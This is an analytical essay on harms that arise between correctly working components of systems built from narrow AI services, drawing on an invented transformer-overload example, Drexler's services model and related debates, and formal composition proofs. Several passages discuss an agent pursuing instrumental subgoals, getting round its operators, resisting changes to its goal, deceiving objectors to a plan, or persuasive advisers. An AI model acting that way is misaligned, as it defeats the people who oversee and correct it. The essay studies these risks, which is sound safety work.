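# Harms that no component models in systems built from narrow AI services

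## What it means for a consequence to fall between components

Most large software systems consist of many smaller programs, each with one job. A bank's website may use one program to check passwords, another to score payments for fraud and a third to convert currencies, and different companies may have written them. Developers build AI systems the same way, from narrower systems that translate, forecast, recognise or plan. Such a system can do harm even when every part does its own job correctly, because the harm comes from the parts' combined effect, which no part was designed to track.

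Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very capable AI could take the form of a large pool of task-focused systems, which he called comprehensive AI services, with no need for a single all-purpose machine pursuing its own goals. He defines services as tasks performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. The usual short definition, in LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, is narrower. It describes a *service* as an AI system that carries out a particular task and delivers a result of limited scope, using limited time and resources. Machine translation is a clear example, because the job ends when the system returns the translated text.

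A *component* is any part of a larger system that has its own task, such as an AI service, ordinary software, a machine or a person. Its *specification* is what it must do, whether someone wrote that down or trained it in through examples and scores. Calling a component correct means only that it meets its specification.

A *system-level property* belongs to the whole system and its surroundings, and nobody can determine it by examining a single component. Total load on a power line is one example. Safety is another, according to Nancy Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*. An engineer can examine a valve and establish that it is reliable, meaning that it will do what its specification requires under stated conditions for a stated time. But the engineer can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

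A *consequence gap* occurs when every component meets its specification, but together they cause a harm that none of them represents. A component represents an effect if it holds something that varies with that effect, such as a measured number, a prediction, a warning flag, or the belief of a person on duty. Safety engineers use the broader term *component interaction accident* for losses caused by interactions between components.

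### Four hundred chargers and one transformer

In this invented example, a neighbourhood of 400 homes gets its electricity through one transformer, and every home has an electric car that needs about an hour's charge overnight. A forecasting service predicts that the cheapest hour will be 2 a.m. A charging service, working for one household at a time, schedules each car to charge during that hour. A connection service checks that each charger's 7 kW draw is under the house's 10 kW limit.

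All three are right. At 2 a.m. the 400 homes draw 2,800 kW through a transformer rated at 1,500 kW.

The forecasting service outputs an hour and has no variable for how many homes will act on it. The charging service plans for one car. The connection service correctly finds, for each of the four hundred homes, that 7 kW is within the 10 kW limit, but it doesn't check the total load on the transformer. One remedy was to have half the cars wait an hour. The load would then have been 1,400 kW, not counting whatever else the homes had switched on, and every driver would still have had a charged car by breakfast.

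Simulations based on charging data from real homes show something similar. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, collected charging records from 96 UK households. A company scheduled each car to suit its owner's tariff, typically cheapest between 23:30 and 05:30, without any information about the load on the network. The researchers fed the records into simulated networks of 120 and 205 homes and raised the share of homes with an electric car from 10% to 80%. A new peak appeared at about one in the morning. Beyond 30%, it was higher than the evening peak, which network operators normally build for, and at worst it was between 2.4 and 4 times as high. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) also started from real charging sessions. It moved the managed sessions to midnight, when the cheap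 rate would begin. On several days of the week it examined, the resulting peak was well above that of unmanaged charging.

How far this scales is less certain than it looks. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies, nearly all of which found a new peak of this kind, and noted that 34 of the 38 simulations among them held the electricity price fixed however many cars were charging. In Hirth's own simulation, with half the households charging by price, the local peak rose by 260% under fixed prices (after an adjustment for the extra electricity the cars use). When the price instead rose in the hours when many cars were charging, the cars spread out their charging and the peak rose by 5%.

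That relief comes from a national market, though, and 400 homes cannot move a national price. In Hirth's model, the peak returns when cars cluster in a few areas, and a single neighbourhood acting alone gets the same result as under fixed prices. Hirth also assumes that electricity retailers correctly foresee how their customers will respond, but he reports anecdotal evidence that they currently do not. The invented neighbourhood therefore fairly represents a street that adopts electric cars early, but probably not a whole country.

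### Five ways a gap arises

Engineers usually check a large system by checking its parts. According to Leveson, this assumes that the parts are not subject to feedback loops or non-linear interactions, that a part behaves the same inside the whole as it does alone, and that the rules for putting the parts together are simple enough to consider separately. Where these assumptions fail, a consequence can fall between components in at least five ways. These overlap, and a real case may involve more than one.

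1. Acceptable effects add up to too much. Each charger's 7 kW is harmless, and 400 of them overload the transformer.
2. Components take conflicting actions on the same thing. A ventilation service opens the windows to clear stale air while a heating service burns gas to hold the room at 21 degrees, and both hit their targets all winter at a ruinous cost in fuel.
3. Outputs feed back into one another. If the forecasting service learns from last night's load, it marks 2 a.m. as expensive and names 3 a.m., every charger moves there, and the next forecast sends them all back.
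4. Assumptions do not match at an interface. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that Leveson discusses, took noise from a sensor as the sign of touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.
5. Two outputs together permit what neither permits alone. An access service unlocks a high-voltage cabinet for a technician with a valid pass, a power service restores the current on schedule, and the technician can now touch a live conductor.

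These differences affect how each problem can be found beforehand. A trial with one house will never reveal the overloaded transformer, however long it runs. The conflict over the windows should show up as soon as somebody runs both services in one room. The shifting charging hour will show up only in a trial that lasts several nights. For the lander, a tester would have had to feed the software the noise that the real sensor produced. For the cabinet, somebody has to write down which combinations are dangerous, because neither service's own list of forbidden actions contains an error.

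### Three questions to ask of a case

Did any component represent the consequence? Did any component have the job of preventing it? Could any component have acted in time?

For the invented neighbourhood the answers are no, no and yes, since any charger could have waited if it had received a signal to do so. Other combinations are possible. A fuse on the transformer would be a component with the job of preventing damage, but it would act only once the current was already too high, and 400 homes would lose power. A wall display in a control room may show the total load to people whose duties do not include acting on it.

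In the arrangement that Samende and colleagues studied, the network operator had good reason to care about the transformer but no part in the scheduling. They propose that the operator give each scheduling company a band of capacity, based on past demand and live network conditions, and pay the company for keeping demand inside the band and spreading it out. The total load would then be visible to a component able to act on it, though the real-time version is still future work.

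The British authorities instead regulated the chargers themselves. The UK government's *Electric vehicle smart charging government response* describes the concern that large numbers of chargers switching on or off at the same moment could destabilise the grid. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require each charger to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds by default, to be capable of waiting up to 1,800 seconds, and to let its owner cancel the delay. The regulator represented the grid when it wrote the rule, so a charger can follow the rule without representing the grid itself. This fits Leveson's account of safety as a set of constraints that a higher level of a system imposes on the behaviour of the level below. A system in which no component represents a consequence may therefore still be protected by a rule from somebody who considered that consequence earlier.

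Such a rule covers only the danger its writers had in mind. In the invented neighbourhood, a random delay of up to ten minutes would make the 2 a.m. rise in demand more gradual, but all 400 cars would still charge together for 50 minutes. Even the 30-minute delay would leave half an hour of full overlap. The Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* says that higher charging demand will require another solution. When the UK government proposed a default off-peak charging time, many respondents warned that naming one such period in law could create a second peak then. The government instead named the hours to avoid, 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays, partly so that manufacturers would use the remaining hours in different ways.

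All three answers depend on where one draws the edge of the system. Nothing in the system represents the transformer if only the three services are counted, but something does if the system also includes the engineer at the network company who watches the transformer's temperature. Neither boundary is the true one, but an argument should use the same boundary throughout, because changing it partway can make any conclusion seem justified.

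### Faults, misuse and emergent agency

If a charger with a 7 kW limit drew 12 kW, it would be violating its specification. This is a component fault, and a test of that charger alone can find it. Leveson divides accidents into those that come from failures of individual components and those that come from "dysfunctional interactions between non-failed components".

The person who put the three services together forgot about the transformer, and that was a mistake. The forecasting service could have named different hours for different homes, the charging service could have planned for the whole street, or the connection service could have kept a running total. Any of these would have prevented the overload, so the fault does not clearly lie in the connection service's specification, even if a decent one would have mentioned the transformer. Testing the services against the specifications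 they actually had would not have revealed a problem in any of them.

Deliberate misuse can produce the same physical result. An intruder who took control of the chargers and switched them all on at 2 a.m. would put the same 2,800 kW through the transformer, and the UK government lists cyber-attacks on chargers as a threat to the electricity system. But misuse needs a different defence, because better security keeps the intruder out without stopping 400 legitimate schedules from coinciding. Drexler likewise treats the help AI services could give bad actors as a separate risk. The distinction is less clear when an attacker finds and exploits a consequence gap, though the gap existed before the attack.

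A collection of services might also come to behave like a single agent with a goal. Drexler argues that it need not, but warns that coupled services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. A rough test is to block the harm, since a goal-seeking system would tend to find another way to the same end. If half the homes in the neighbourhood move to a tariff whose cheap hour comes an hour later, the overload disappears, and nothing in the system acts to bring it back because nothing was aiming at it. Drexler expected this kind of trouble too, writing that "unintended, perverse interactions" among some sets of service providers would probably be routine.

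### Kinds of evidence

The charging studies show how much the results depend on the kind of evidence. A simulation can model electric car ownership in up to 80% of homes, a level no field trial has reached, but changing one assumption about prices took Hirth's result from 260% to 5%. Field data don't require that assumption, but they cover only the low levels of ownership that most countries have today.

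Mathematical proofs can establish when safety in the parts guarantees safety in the whole. They hold for every system that satisfies their premises, but they don't establish whether a given real system does. Accident investigations show that a loss of this kind has happened, often in great detail, but they don't show how common it is. Investigators also decide how far back to look, which can determine whether a case looks like a component failure or an interaction. Leveson describes the official report on a helicopter that friendly forces shot down over Iraq in 1994. The report listed the helicopter pilots' failure to change radio frequency as an event in the chain, but left out that their commander had made an exception to the frequency rule to deal with a different safety concern. The omission makes the pilots look partly at fault, although they were following orders.

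Hazard analysis, in which engineers search a design for dangerous combinations before anything goes wrong, can show that a harmful combination is possible but is much less useful for estimating how likely it is. Records from telephone networks and deployed software contain many more cases than accident reports do, so patterns emerge, though only among problems that somebody noticed and wrote down. Markets run by algorithms come closest to the situation at issue, because many independent programs act on one another with real stakes, but it is hard to separate the programs' effects from everything else that moved prices that day. Experiments on composed AI systems address this problem directly, since the experimenter can hold the components fixed and change only how they connect. However, these systems are small and chosen by the experimenter.

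## The argument against relying on comprehensive AI services

Drexler proposed AI services in response to a scenario that worried many researchers, in which one AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, then pursues its own goal with whatever resources it can get. His alternative starts from AI research, which already consists of separate tasks, such as proposing a network design, training it and testing the result. Developers can automate these one at a time. Building a new service is also a task, so a pool of services that includes service-building can in time cover any job. The word "comprehensive" refers to this breadth, as "general" does in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that can do any mental task a person can.

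Developers combine smaller services to do bigger jobs. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would contain vision, planning and speech recognition, each with its own training and tests. Drexler expects this to work better than training one system for everything, partly because a separate component can learn from more than one setting. Data from roads alone may contain very few examples of a child running after a ball, but a general model of how people behave would cover that case if its training data included playgrounds.

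### Why the services need not form one agent

Many people in AI safety had assumed that a system built from rational agents would itself behave like one large agent. Discussions of this assumption usually start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome.

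Drexler accepts the theorem but denies that much follows from it. A program that does nothing meets its conditions, as does one that acts only once and so cannot contradict itself. A translation service can meet them with a "goal" that extends no further than the text it is translating. The result also doesn't carry over from individual services to the system they form. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of separate agents, and in many games rational players settle on one outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Services may also compete or have the job of criticising one another, and a client can consult one and then its rival. Treating the pool of services as a single mind assumes that the client doesn't have this option.

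Drexler's claim that a pool of AI services need not have a common goal seems right, but the same game theory also shows that nothing in the pool has to manage the combined result. Four hundred charging services that overload a transformer are a fair example of a group that maximises nothing. Drexler's proposal removes the agent that might pursue the wrong goal, but it also removes the one component that would have modelled all the effects together.

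### Drexler's safety measures

As a safeguard, Drexler wants each service to have a narrow task but as much knowledge of the world as it can use. His model case is machine translation. Good translation takes some grasp of sport, chemistry, history and human motives, yet the task is still to take in one string of text and return another. Nobody had to define translation formally to keep the task narrow, because the training data, the scoring and the limits on computing power fixed it in practice.

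Drexler also proposed models that predict human approval. Developers would train them on the enormous body of news, court records, advice columns and fiction that shows what people do and what others think of it, and would ask the public to invent cases that fool the model. Other services could then check a plan against the predicted reaction. Drexler admits that criteria for approval might be fairly simple for a self-driving car but "intractable" for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, which are the tasks where a check would matter most. He also notes that predicting whether people would approve of an event is separate from predicting the event itself. Given a plan to charge one car at 2 a.m., such a model would correctly predict approval, but the effect on the transformer would have to be predicted separately.

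Drexler divides large tasks, such as engineering a new product, among several services. One service talks with the client and turns wishes into a rough concept, another turns the concept into technical specifications, and a core loop generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. Designs that survive screening and comparison with rivals may go into use, and experience in use informs later designs. No service in the chain has the task of improving itself or steering the world. Drexler considers human oversight part of the service's value, since design includes finding out what people want. But he grants that oversight is "not enough to avoid enormous problems", because people can ask for things that turn out badly. He therefore wants services that explore the perverse consequences of a proposal, report them to users and regulators, and continue monitoring after deployment.

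That already partly addresses the consequence gap. But the exploring and reporting cover one proposal at a time, and the trouble with the chargers arose even though each proposal was fine by itself.

Drexler's list of dangers also comes close to covering the gap. It includes misuse, coupled services that accidentally become agent-like, and services that help people build dangerous agents, disrupt jobs and privacy, or please the people they harm. He sees no clear line between agents and non-agents, so to address accidental agency he asks for research on how to design stable and transparent systems and on which systems are liable to become agent-like. But a search for agent-like behaviour would miss the overloaded transformer, since nothing in that case has a goal. For unexpected behaviour that involves no agent, he proposes that developers notice which architectures produce it and avoid them,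 perhaps using AI tools to analyse proposed designs. However, developers can notice the misbehaviour only after it has happened somewhere, preferably in a test.

### The objection, premise by premise

Written out as an argument, the objection to relying on services goes like this:

1. Each service represents only what its own task requires.
2. Some serious harms come from the combined effects of many services, and no single task requires representing those effects.
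3. Nobody can count on a system to avoid a harm that nothing in it represents.
4. Adding more services will not reliably close the gap.

Conclusion: nobody can count on a system of services to avoid these harms, even if every service meets its specification.

The claim that services represent only what their tasks require is false if taken literally, as translation shows. It conflates two situations. A forecasting service trained only on past prices could not predict the overload, whatever anyone asked it. A service built on a large language model very probably contains the fact that transformers have limits, and could do the multiplication, but its task is to name an hour. An engineer can tell the two apart by giving the service the number of homes and the transformer's rating and asking what will happen. The service needs more data if it lacks the knowledge, and a different task if it has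 the knowledge but doesn't use it.

Some of Drexler's own measures would help services model such harms, but others would make this harder. He recommends broad knowledge for some services, but he also recommends limiting what information a service receives, because a component cannot use or pass on what it does not have. He also wants developers to penalise services for using computing power, so that training removes modelling that the task does not need. He writes that optimised components will have no spare time to "daydream about world domination", but this means they will also have no spare time to consider the transformer.

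Drexler replies that developers can add a penalty for unintended effects on people to a service's training objective, so that harder optimisation will reduce side effects. This is a good reply when a single service causes the side effect, but some harms arise only from several services together. Suppose a neighbourhood's electric cars each draw 7 kW from a transformer rated at 1,500 kW. The first 214 cars draw 1,498 kW and do no harm, but the 215th raises the load to 1,505 kW and overloads the transformer. A charging service that counted its own side effects would find none unless it received the other services' plans.

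So the first premise needs rewording: each service *acts* only on what its task requires. The argument works just as well with that version.

One premise of the argument is that some harms fall outside every service's task. The car-charging studies provide real schedules that cause such harms, and there are formal proofs that safety in each part does not guarantee safety in the whole. But people choose how to define tasks, and someone could define a charging service whose task includes effects on the street. The premise is therefore a claim about how people tend to divide up work. It holds as long as the divisions follow what clients pay for, which for a driver is a charged car.

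Vojta Kovařík's attempt at an abstract model helps to make this exact. Kovařík thought researchers had done little with the services idea because nobody could state it formally. In his version each service takes inputs, produces outputs and learns from a loss function, which measures how badly it has done. The services connect to one another, and people may provide some of them. Call the output of service *i* yᵢ and its loss Lᵢ. For the chargers, yᵢ is the power that car *i* draws at 2 a.m., and the harm is

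H = max(0, y₁ + y₂ + … + y₄₀₀ − 1,500),

which comes to 1,300 kW when every car draws 7 kW. Each Lᵢ can be as low as it will go while H is large, because no Lᵢ contains the sum. The notation solves nothing by itself. Kovařík's list of open problems ran from correlated errors and unwanted agency to blackmail and unemployment, which is not far short of asking how a society should handle new technology. Still, a remedy has only a few places to go. Someone can put H into the existing losses, create a new service that has H as its concern, or limit the outputs from outside.

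The British random-delay rule counts against the third premise because it limits chargers from outside, without any charger having to represent the grid. Drexler's monitoring after deployment also counts against it. If a harm is small, frequent and reversible, people can write a rule after it first happens. The premise still holds for harms that nobody has foreseen and that nobody can undo once they happen. That class is smaller than the objection suggests, but it includes the harms people most want to avoid.

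### Adding a service that looks for consequences

The fourth premise was at issue in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report. Wei Dai complained that Drexler treated the human side of the problem mainly as a question of what people might choose to do with their new capabilities. Dai wanted to ask how to design systems of humans and AI to minimise the total risk.

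Shah thought the services model gave reason for optimism. Safety under that model already depends on services for testing, monitoring and adversarial checking. Adding others seemed "fairly easy" to him. These would consider how disruptive a new technology will be, whether a plan closes off options people may later want, how unsettled human values are, and what blind spots people have.

Dai asked how anyone would build protective services such as one that assesses disruption. There are few past examples to train on, and they are hard to generalise to new technologies and social situations, so a service based on narrow methods could easily miss novel consequences. Someone might instead base it on a general-purpose reasoner, but Dai argued that this would come too late. AI would already have created many technologies that are risky for people to face, and the reasoner could replace many of the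 narrow services, so the world would no longer fit the services model.

Shah said he couldn't really explain how to implement the services. He was confident because AI generally takes on more complex tasks over time, and because he thought people could keep breaking hard questions into smaller ones until existing systems could handle each one. Dai found this sensible and restated his worry in the same terms. If complex services are built on simpler ones, the services that matter most for safety may appear only near the top of the hierarchy, or outside it altogether, while it would be hard to limit access to the simpler ones. Shah replied that this seemed right and that he didn't think anyone was arguing against it.

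The exchange ended with a concession about timing, though neither man offered evidence about the order in which real services appear. Dai's point about scarce data is strong for new kinds of consequences, but it does not apply to the transformer, where the assessing service would only have to add up loads. That service would still need the companies that schedule the cars to share their plans, and someone would have to give it the power to make a car wait. The fourth premise is therefore false for effects that people already know how to measure, though it is plausible for effects that nobody has thought to measure.

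An assessor would also be a component with a specification of its own, and its specification could go wrong. It would advise people whether to go ahead with something, and a badly trained adviser may slant its advice. Drexler has a useful analysis of this. Suppose developers score advice by the results it brings about. The expected score is then roughly

P(client accepts the advice) × value of the result if the client accepts it.

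Training can raise that score by making the advice better or by making it more persuasive. If developers score only the value of the result when the advice is accepted, persuasion doesn't raise the score, and an assessor would have no incentive to manipulate anyone. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour advisers whose messages appeal to people. A service that mainly delivers bad news about profitable plans is poorly placed to compete with them.

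### Powerful services, weak services and the overseer

Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) raises a more general difficulty. Making each service more powerful makes it harder to ensure that the service is safe by itself, but weaker services are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

His argument for the second half is that many complex tasks cannot be divided cleanly into subtasks. To write the post, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He had formed it from conversations, essays and background knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how one service that understood it would pass that understanding to an essay-writing service. He doubted that modules with jobs and interfaces people can understand would perform as well as modules a system learns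 for itself, though he did not object to modules in general.

This bears on the consequence gap, because the work of assessing a combined effect can also be hard to divide. A team of services could split the transformer's load into 400 numbers and add them up, but it couldn't predict that way whether a new technology will leave people with fewer choices in twenty years. An assessor may need to consider that whole question at once, which would make it one of the powerful services that are hard to check.

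Ngo then argues that even with many bounded modules, combining them for unfamiliar tasks would take a broad understanding of the world. A service trained to do this would allocate other services' work on a large scale, and it might need very long training episodes to be able to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it turned out to have a goal, it could use every other service to pursue that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would answer that this service could itself consist of bounded services, in which case their real disagreement is about how well a system divided this way could compete.

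The overseer is also the natural place to represent combined effects, since it is the only component that sees all the others. But an overseer that sees and directs everything looks a lot like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. People could separate the two functions by having one service receive everyone's plans and report their combined effects, while humans or other services make the decisions. An assessor scored in Drexler's conditional way would fit the reporting role. However, reports take time to read, and Ngo expects strong pressure to remove people from decisions wherever they slow things down.

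### What foundation models change

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Developers went on to train foundation models, large models that learn from very broad data, and adapt them cheaply to particular jobs. Many readers of the report had instead pictured developers training a separate model for each task, using as little computing power as they could. To illustrate the savings with invented figures, if automating each task from scratch cost $1 trillion, firms would work through the tasks slowly. If one general model cost $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but each later one would cost only $1 billion.

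A translation service and a charging planner can now be the same model with different instructions, so "narrow" describes the task and gives little indication of what the model contains. This weakens the original objection because more services contain the relevant knowledge, even when nobody asked for it. But large models are expensive to run, so firms have a reason to compress an adapted model until it holds little beyond its task, which removes that knowledge. General knowledge also can't replace current information. For example, a model that contains everything in print about electrical transformers still can't determine from that how many neighbours have plugged in tonight.

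Services adapted from the same model may inherit the same mistakes. Drexler's protection against dishonest services relied on many diverse critics, any one of which could expose a misleading answer. If the planner and its critics come from one model, they may all overlook the same consequence, even if none of them is dishonest.

Dai expected a general reasoner to supersede separate AI services. This has partly happened. One model has replaced many separate systems, but people still give it separate jobs.

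Drexler revisited the model in 2023 and conceded some points. He had imagined specialised systems, but a single technology turned out to be able to translate, summarise, converse and write code, and he now argued that general ability makes specialising easier. He granted that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his claim that a unified agent would be more complex than a set of services, and that a model able to play human characters could readily play a dangerous agent. He thought events had supported his view on approval, since language models can predict what people would object to. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more useful or safer than an organisation of task-focused ones. He also argued that greater capability tends to raise demand, so more copies run, use more resources and have more unintended side effects.

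### Groups of agents as the thing to make safe

By late 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind were considering the safety of whole systems as well as single models. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) credit Drexler's model as a precedent and argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report, though none of them could do financial analysis alone. One agent coordinates, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis in code.

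They give two main reasons to expect this. Skills are uneven, so a group can cover a range of tasks that no single member can, and for most tasks a cheap specialist makes more business sense than an expensive frontier model. The unevenness argument has lost some force since they wrote. They cited software tasks of under three hours as the limit for most models, whereas METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The cost argument doesn't depend on how long a task models can complete.

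Tomašev and colleagues come closest to the consequence gap when they turn from new abilities to new harms. They argue that interacting agents may behave harmfully as a group in ways that might not be predictable from each agent's properties. They mention collusion, coordination failures and the "problem of many hands", which is the difficulty of saying who is accountable for an outcome when very many agents contribute to it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork hypothesis, describes a gap between verifying the safety of each agent and assuring the safety of the system.

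Tomašev and colleagues propose a defence with four layers: the design of the market in which agents trade services, basic safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. In the first layer, they would separate the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, let agents reach outside data only through vetted channels, and have people check outputs before they affect anything real. They would also use incentives within the market to steer the agents as a group.

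Prices can inform agents about a combined effect that they do not otherwise represent, as they did for Hirth's simulated chargers. But the price has to include the effect, so someone must have thought of the effect beforehand. The layered defence also depends on its layers failing for largely unrelated reasons, as the paper proposing it acknowledges. That condition is hard to meet if the agents, the monitors and regulators' tools all derive from a few foundation models.

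Much of the proposal is about recognising when a patchwork has become generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watch for stable clusters of agents that work together closely. These signs are sensible to monitor if the worry is a new and powerful group agent, but they would not identify the charging services, which never exchange a message and gain no ability from one another.

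### The case for a single agent

If the harm arises because no component models the whole system, the obvious alternative is to build one that does. A single planner for the entire street would model the total load. It would have the schedules of all 400 households, which separate planners have to guess or can't get because of commercial secrecy. If the transformer failed, it would be clear which system had planned the charging. Shah expects services to come first but thinks integrated systems will gradually replace them at particular tasks, given enough computing power, data and model capacity. If so, integrated systems may also be better at foreseeing side effects. Experiments that compare single agents with groups provide some evidence about this, but they cannot settle it for systems much more capable than today's.

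However, a planner that predicts a harm won't necessarily avoid it. If it is scored only on cheap charging and the blackout would harm someone else, it could predict the overload accurately and go ahead. It takes more care only if its objective includes the transformer, and whoever writes the objective has to think of that, just as the designer of the services would. The planner's advantage is that once its objective includes the effect, it doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. This holds only while it is the sole planner. If each electricity company runs its own all-seeing agent, preventing the harm again requires cooperation, this time between the agents.

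The other danger is that a complete model of the world includes the people in charge. An agent with an open-ended goal can work out that money, computing power and staying switched on would help with almost any goal. Researchers call these convergent instrumental subgoals. The agent can also work out who might interfere, and it would need the same knowledge to get round its operators as to protect the transformer.

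Services may have this problem too. Dai asked what would stop a bounded planning service, told to plan a cure for cancer, from producing a plan that caused human extinction and deceived anyone who might object. Shah answered that the troublesome subgoals would belong to the plan, not the service, and he thought this made them easier to find and fix, though he couldn't fully explain why. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software and would have people break it into narrower tasks. Dai worried that someone in a hurry might remove human review of the plan and connect the planner directly to a system that executes it.

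With services, people can at least read a plan and choose to leave out a connection. An integrated agent may allow neither, and in Shah's account of the worst case it would not let anyone change its goal. An overloaded transformer, by contrast, does not resist repair. This difference seems to be the best reason for preferring services despite the consequence gap. Ngo, who doubted much else in Drexler's model, also judged that superintelligent systems of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than unified agents pursuing unbounded goals.

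But he doubted that people would stop at services. When a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI system proposes or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep them. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with the instruction to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

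## Formal results on when safety carries over from parts to whole

The objection to relying on AI services rests on the assumption that a system can be unsafe even though each of its parts is safe. A property *composes* if the whole has it whenever every part has it. Computer scientists have studied composition since the early 1980s, for ordinary software and for computers that hold secrets, and have proved that some useful properties compose and others don't. At least one weakens by a calculable amount when parts are combined.

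### Safety as a property of runs

The word "safety" has a technical meaning in these proofs. A *run* is the complete, possibly endless, step-by-step record of a system's inputs and outputs. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) starts from Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's framework, which treats a property as the set of all runs that satisfy it. A system has the property if every run it can produce is in that set. A *safety property* is one that a run can violate only at some definite moment, so a finite part of the record proves the violation and nothing later can undo it.

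"The load on the transformer never exceeds 1,500 kW" is a safety property, because a single reading of 1,505 kW proves a violation. "Every car eventually charges" is a *liveness property*, meaning that something has to happen sooner or later. No finite record can prove that it was violated, because a car that has waited three weeks may still charge tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in "every car is full by 7 a.m.", makes it a safety property instead, because anyone can check at 7 a.m.

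The technical distinction between safety and liveness has little to do with harm. "The program never prints the letter q" is a safety property. A hospital's duty to treat every patient eventually is a liveness property, though people may die if the hospital fails to do so. Some important properties are neither. One of McLean's examples is average response time over all possible runs, because it cannot be judged from a single run.

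### Guarantees that depend on each other

Few components behave correctly in every environment, so an engineer usually writes an *assume-guarantee contract*, E ⇒ M, where E is what the component assumes about its environment and M is what it guarantees in return. Abadi and Lamport (1993) point out in *Composing Specifications* that combining these contracts is difficult because a component has to behave correctly only if its environment does, and each component is part of the others' environment.

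Suppose a car charger must keep its current at or below 32 amps as long as the voltage is at least 220 volts, and a voltage regulator must keep the voltage at or above 220 volts as long as the current is at most 32 amps. If the voltage dips to 200 volts, the charger draws 35 amps to keep delivering 7 kW, which its contract allows because the voltage is below 220. The regulator then leaves the voltage at 200, which its contract allows because the current is above 32 amps. The street has a brownout even though both components satisfy their contracts.

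Write M₁ for the limit on current and M₂ for the limit on voltage, and call the two components p₁ and p₂. The obvious rule for combining them is:

p₁ satisfies M₂ ⇒ M₁
p₂ satisfies M₁ ⇒ M₂
therefore p₁ and p₂, run together, satisfy both M₁ and M₂.

*A Logical View of Composition* gives the rule in this form but warns that it is not valid in general because the reasoning is circular. An "if… then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" half is false. At 200 volts and 35 amps, both "if" halves are false, so both contracts hold even though both guarantees fail.

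Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy solved this problem in 1981 by counting steps. Each component must satisfy its guarantee at the start, and at every later step if its environment has met its assumption up to the previous step. The proof is then a short induction. Both guarantees hold at step 0. If both have held up to step n, neither component's assumption has failed yet, so both guarantees must hold at step n + 1. The brownout can't happen because one of the components would have to break its guarantee first, which neither contract now permits.

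Abadi and Lamport later adopted a similar condition in *Conjoining Specifications*, which requires the guarantee M to stay true for at least one step longer than the assumption E. They had previously used the plain E ⇒ M and found it too permissive. Under the plain version, a charger could break its guarantee at 1 a.m. and still satisfy its contract if the voltage failed at 3 a.m., because the assumption would be false for the night as a whole.

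The extra step limits how components can be designed. A charger that draws more current the instant the voltage dips can't meet the condition, so the manufacturer has to build one that holds its current a little longer. The method is also much weaker for liveness. Two drivers at a narrow bridge might each guarantee to cross eventually if the other does. Both can then wait forever without breaking their guarantees, and the induction doesn't help because there is no moment at which either driver goes wrong.

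### A contract for four hundred chargers

The neighbourhood with the overloaded transformer needs only a simple contract. If every home's charger stays at or below 3.75 kW, then 400 homes draw at most

400 × 3.75 kW = 1,500 kW,

which is exactly the transformer's rating. No charger's guarantee depends on another's, so there is no circle to break. As with the British random-delay rule, no charger has to represent the transformer either.

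The internal workings of the charging service don't matter either. No one can currently prove what a large trained model will output, but a simple limiter in the charger can cap the power at 3.75 kW whatever the model requests. The proof then only has to cover the limiter, however complicated the model is. This may be the most useful feature of contracts for systems built from AI services.

The contract wastes capacity when few cars are plugged in. If only 100 owners plug in, it allows them 375 kW between them, a quarter of what the transformer can carry. All 100 could have charged at the full 7 kW, for a total of 700 kW. Instead, a car that needs an hour at full power takes an hour and 52 minutes.

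Any fixed set of individual limits on a shared resource either allows some unsafe combinations or rules out some safe ones. Suppose two chargers share a cable rated at 10 kW. Either can safely draw 8 kW while the other draws 2 kW. But limits that allow each charger 8 kW also allow both to draw it at once, for a total of 16 kW. Limits of 5 kW each are safe, but they rule out the 8-and-2 split.

A more flexible contract would allow each charger 1,500/n kW, up to its maximum of 7 kW, where n is the number of cars charging. Up to 214 cars could then charge at full power. But some component would have to count the cars, and the count would have to reach the chargers in time. If 200 cars are charging at 7 kW and another 200 join before the count updates, the load is back at 2,800 kW.

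Even the fixed contract assumes that there are at most 400 homes and, less plausibly, that none of them is using other appliances, such as an oven. If a developer adds 40 houses, the chargers can together draw 1,650 kW under the same limit while each still satisfies its contract. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to that street. Researchers have found bugs in formally verified distributed systems that likewise came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings.

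### Secure parts that leak when connected

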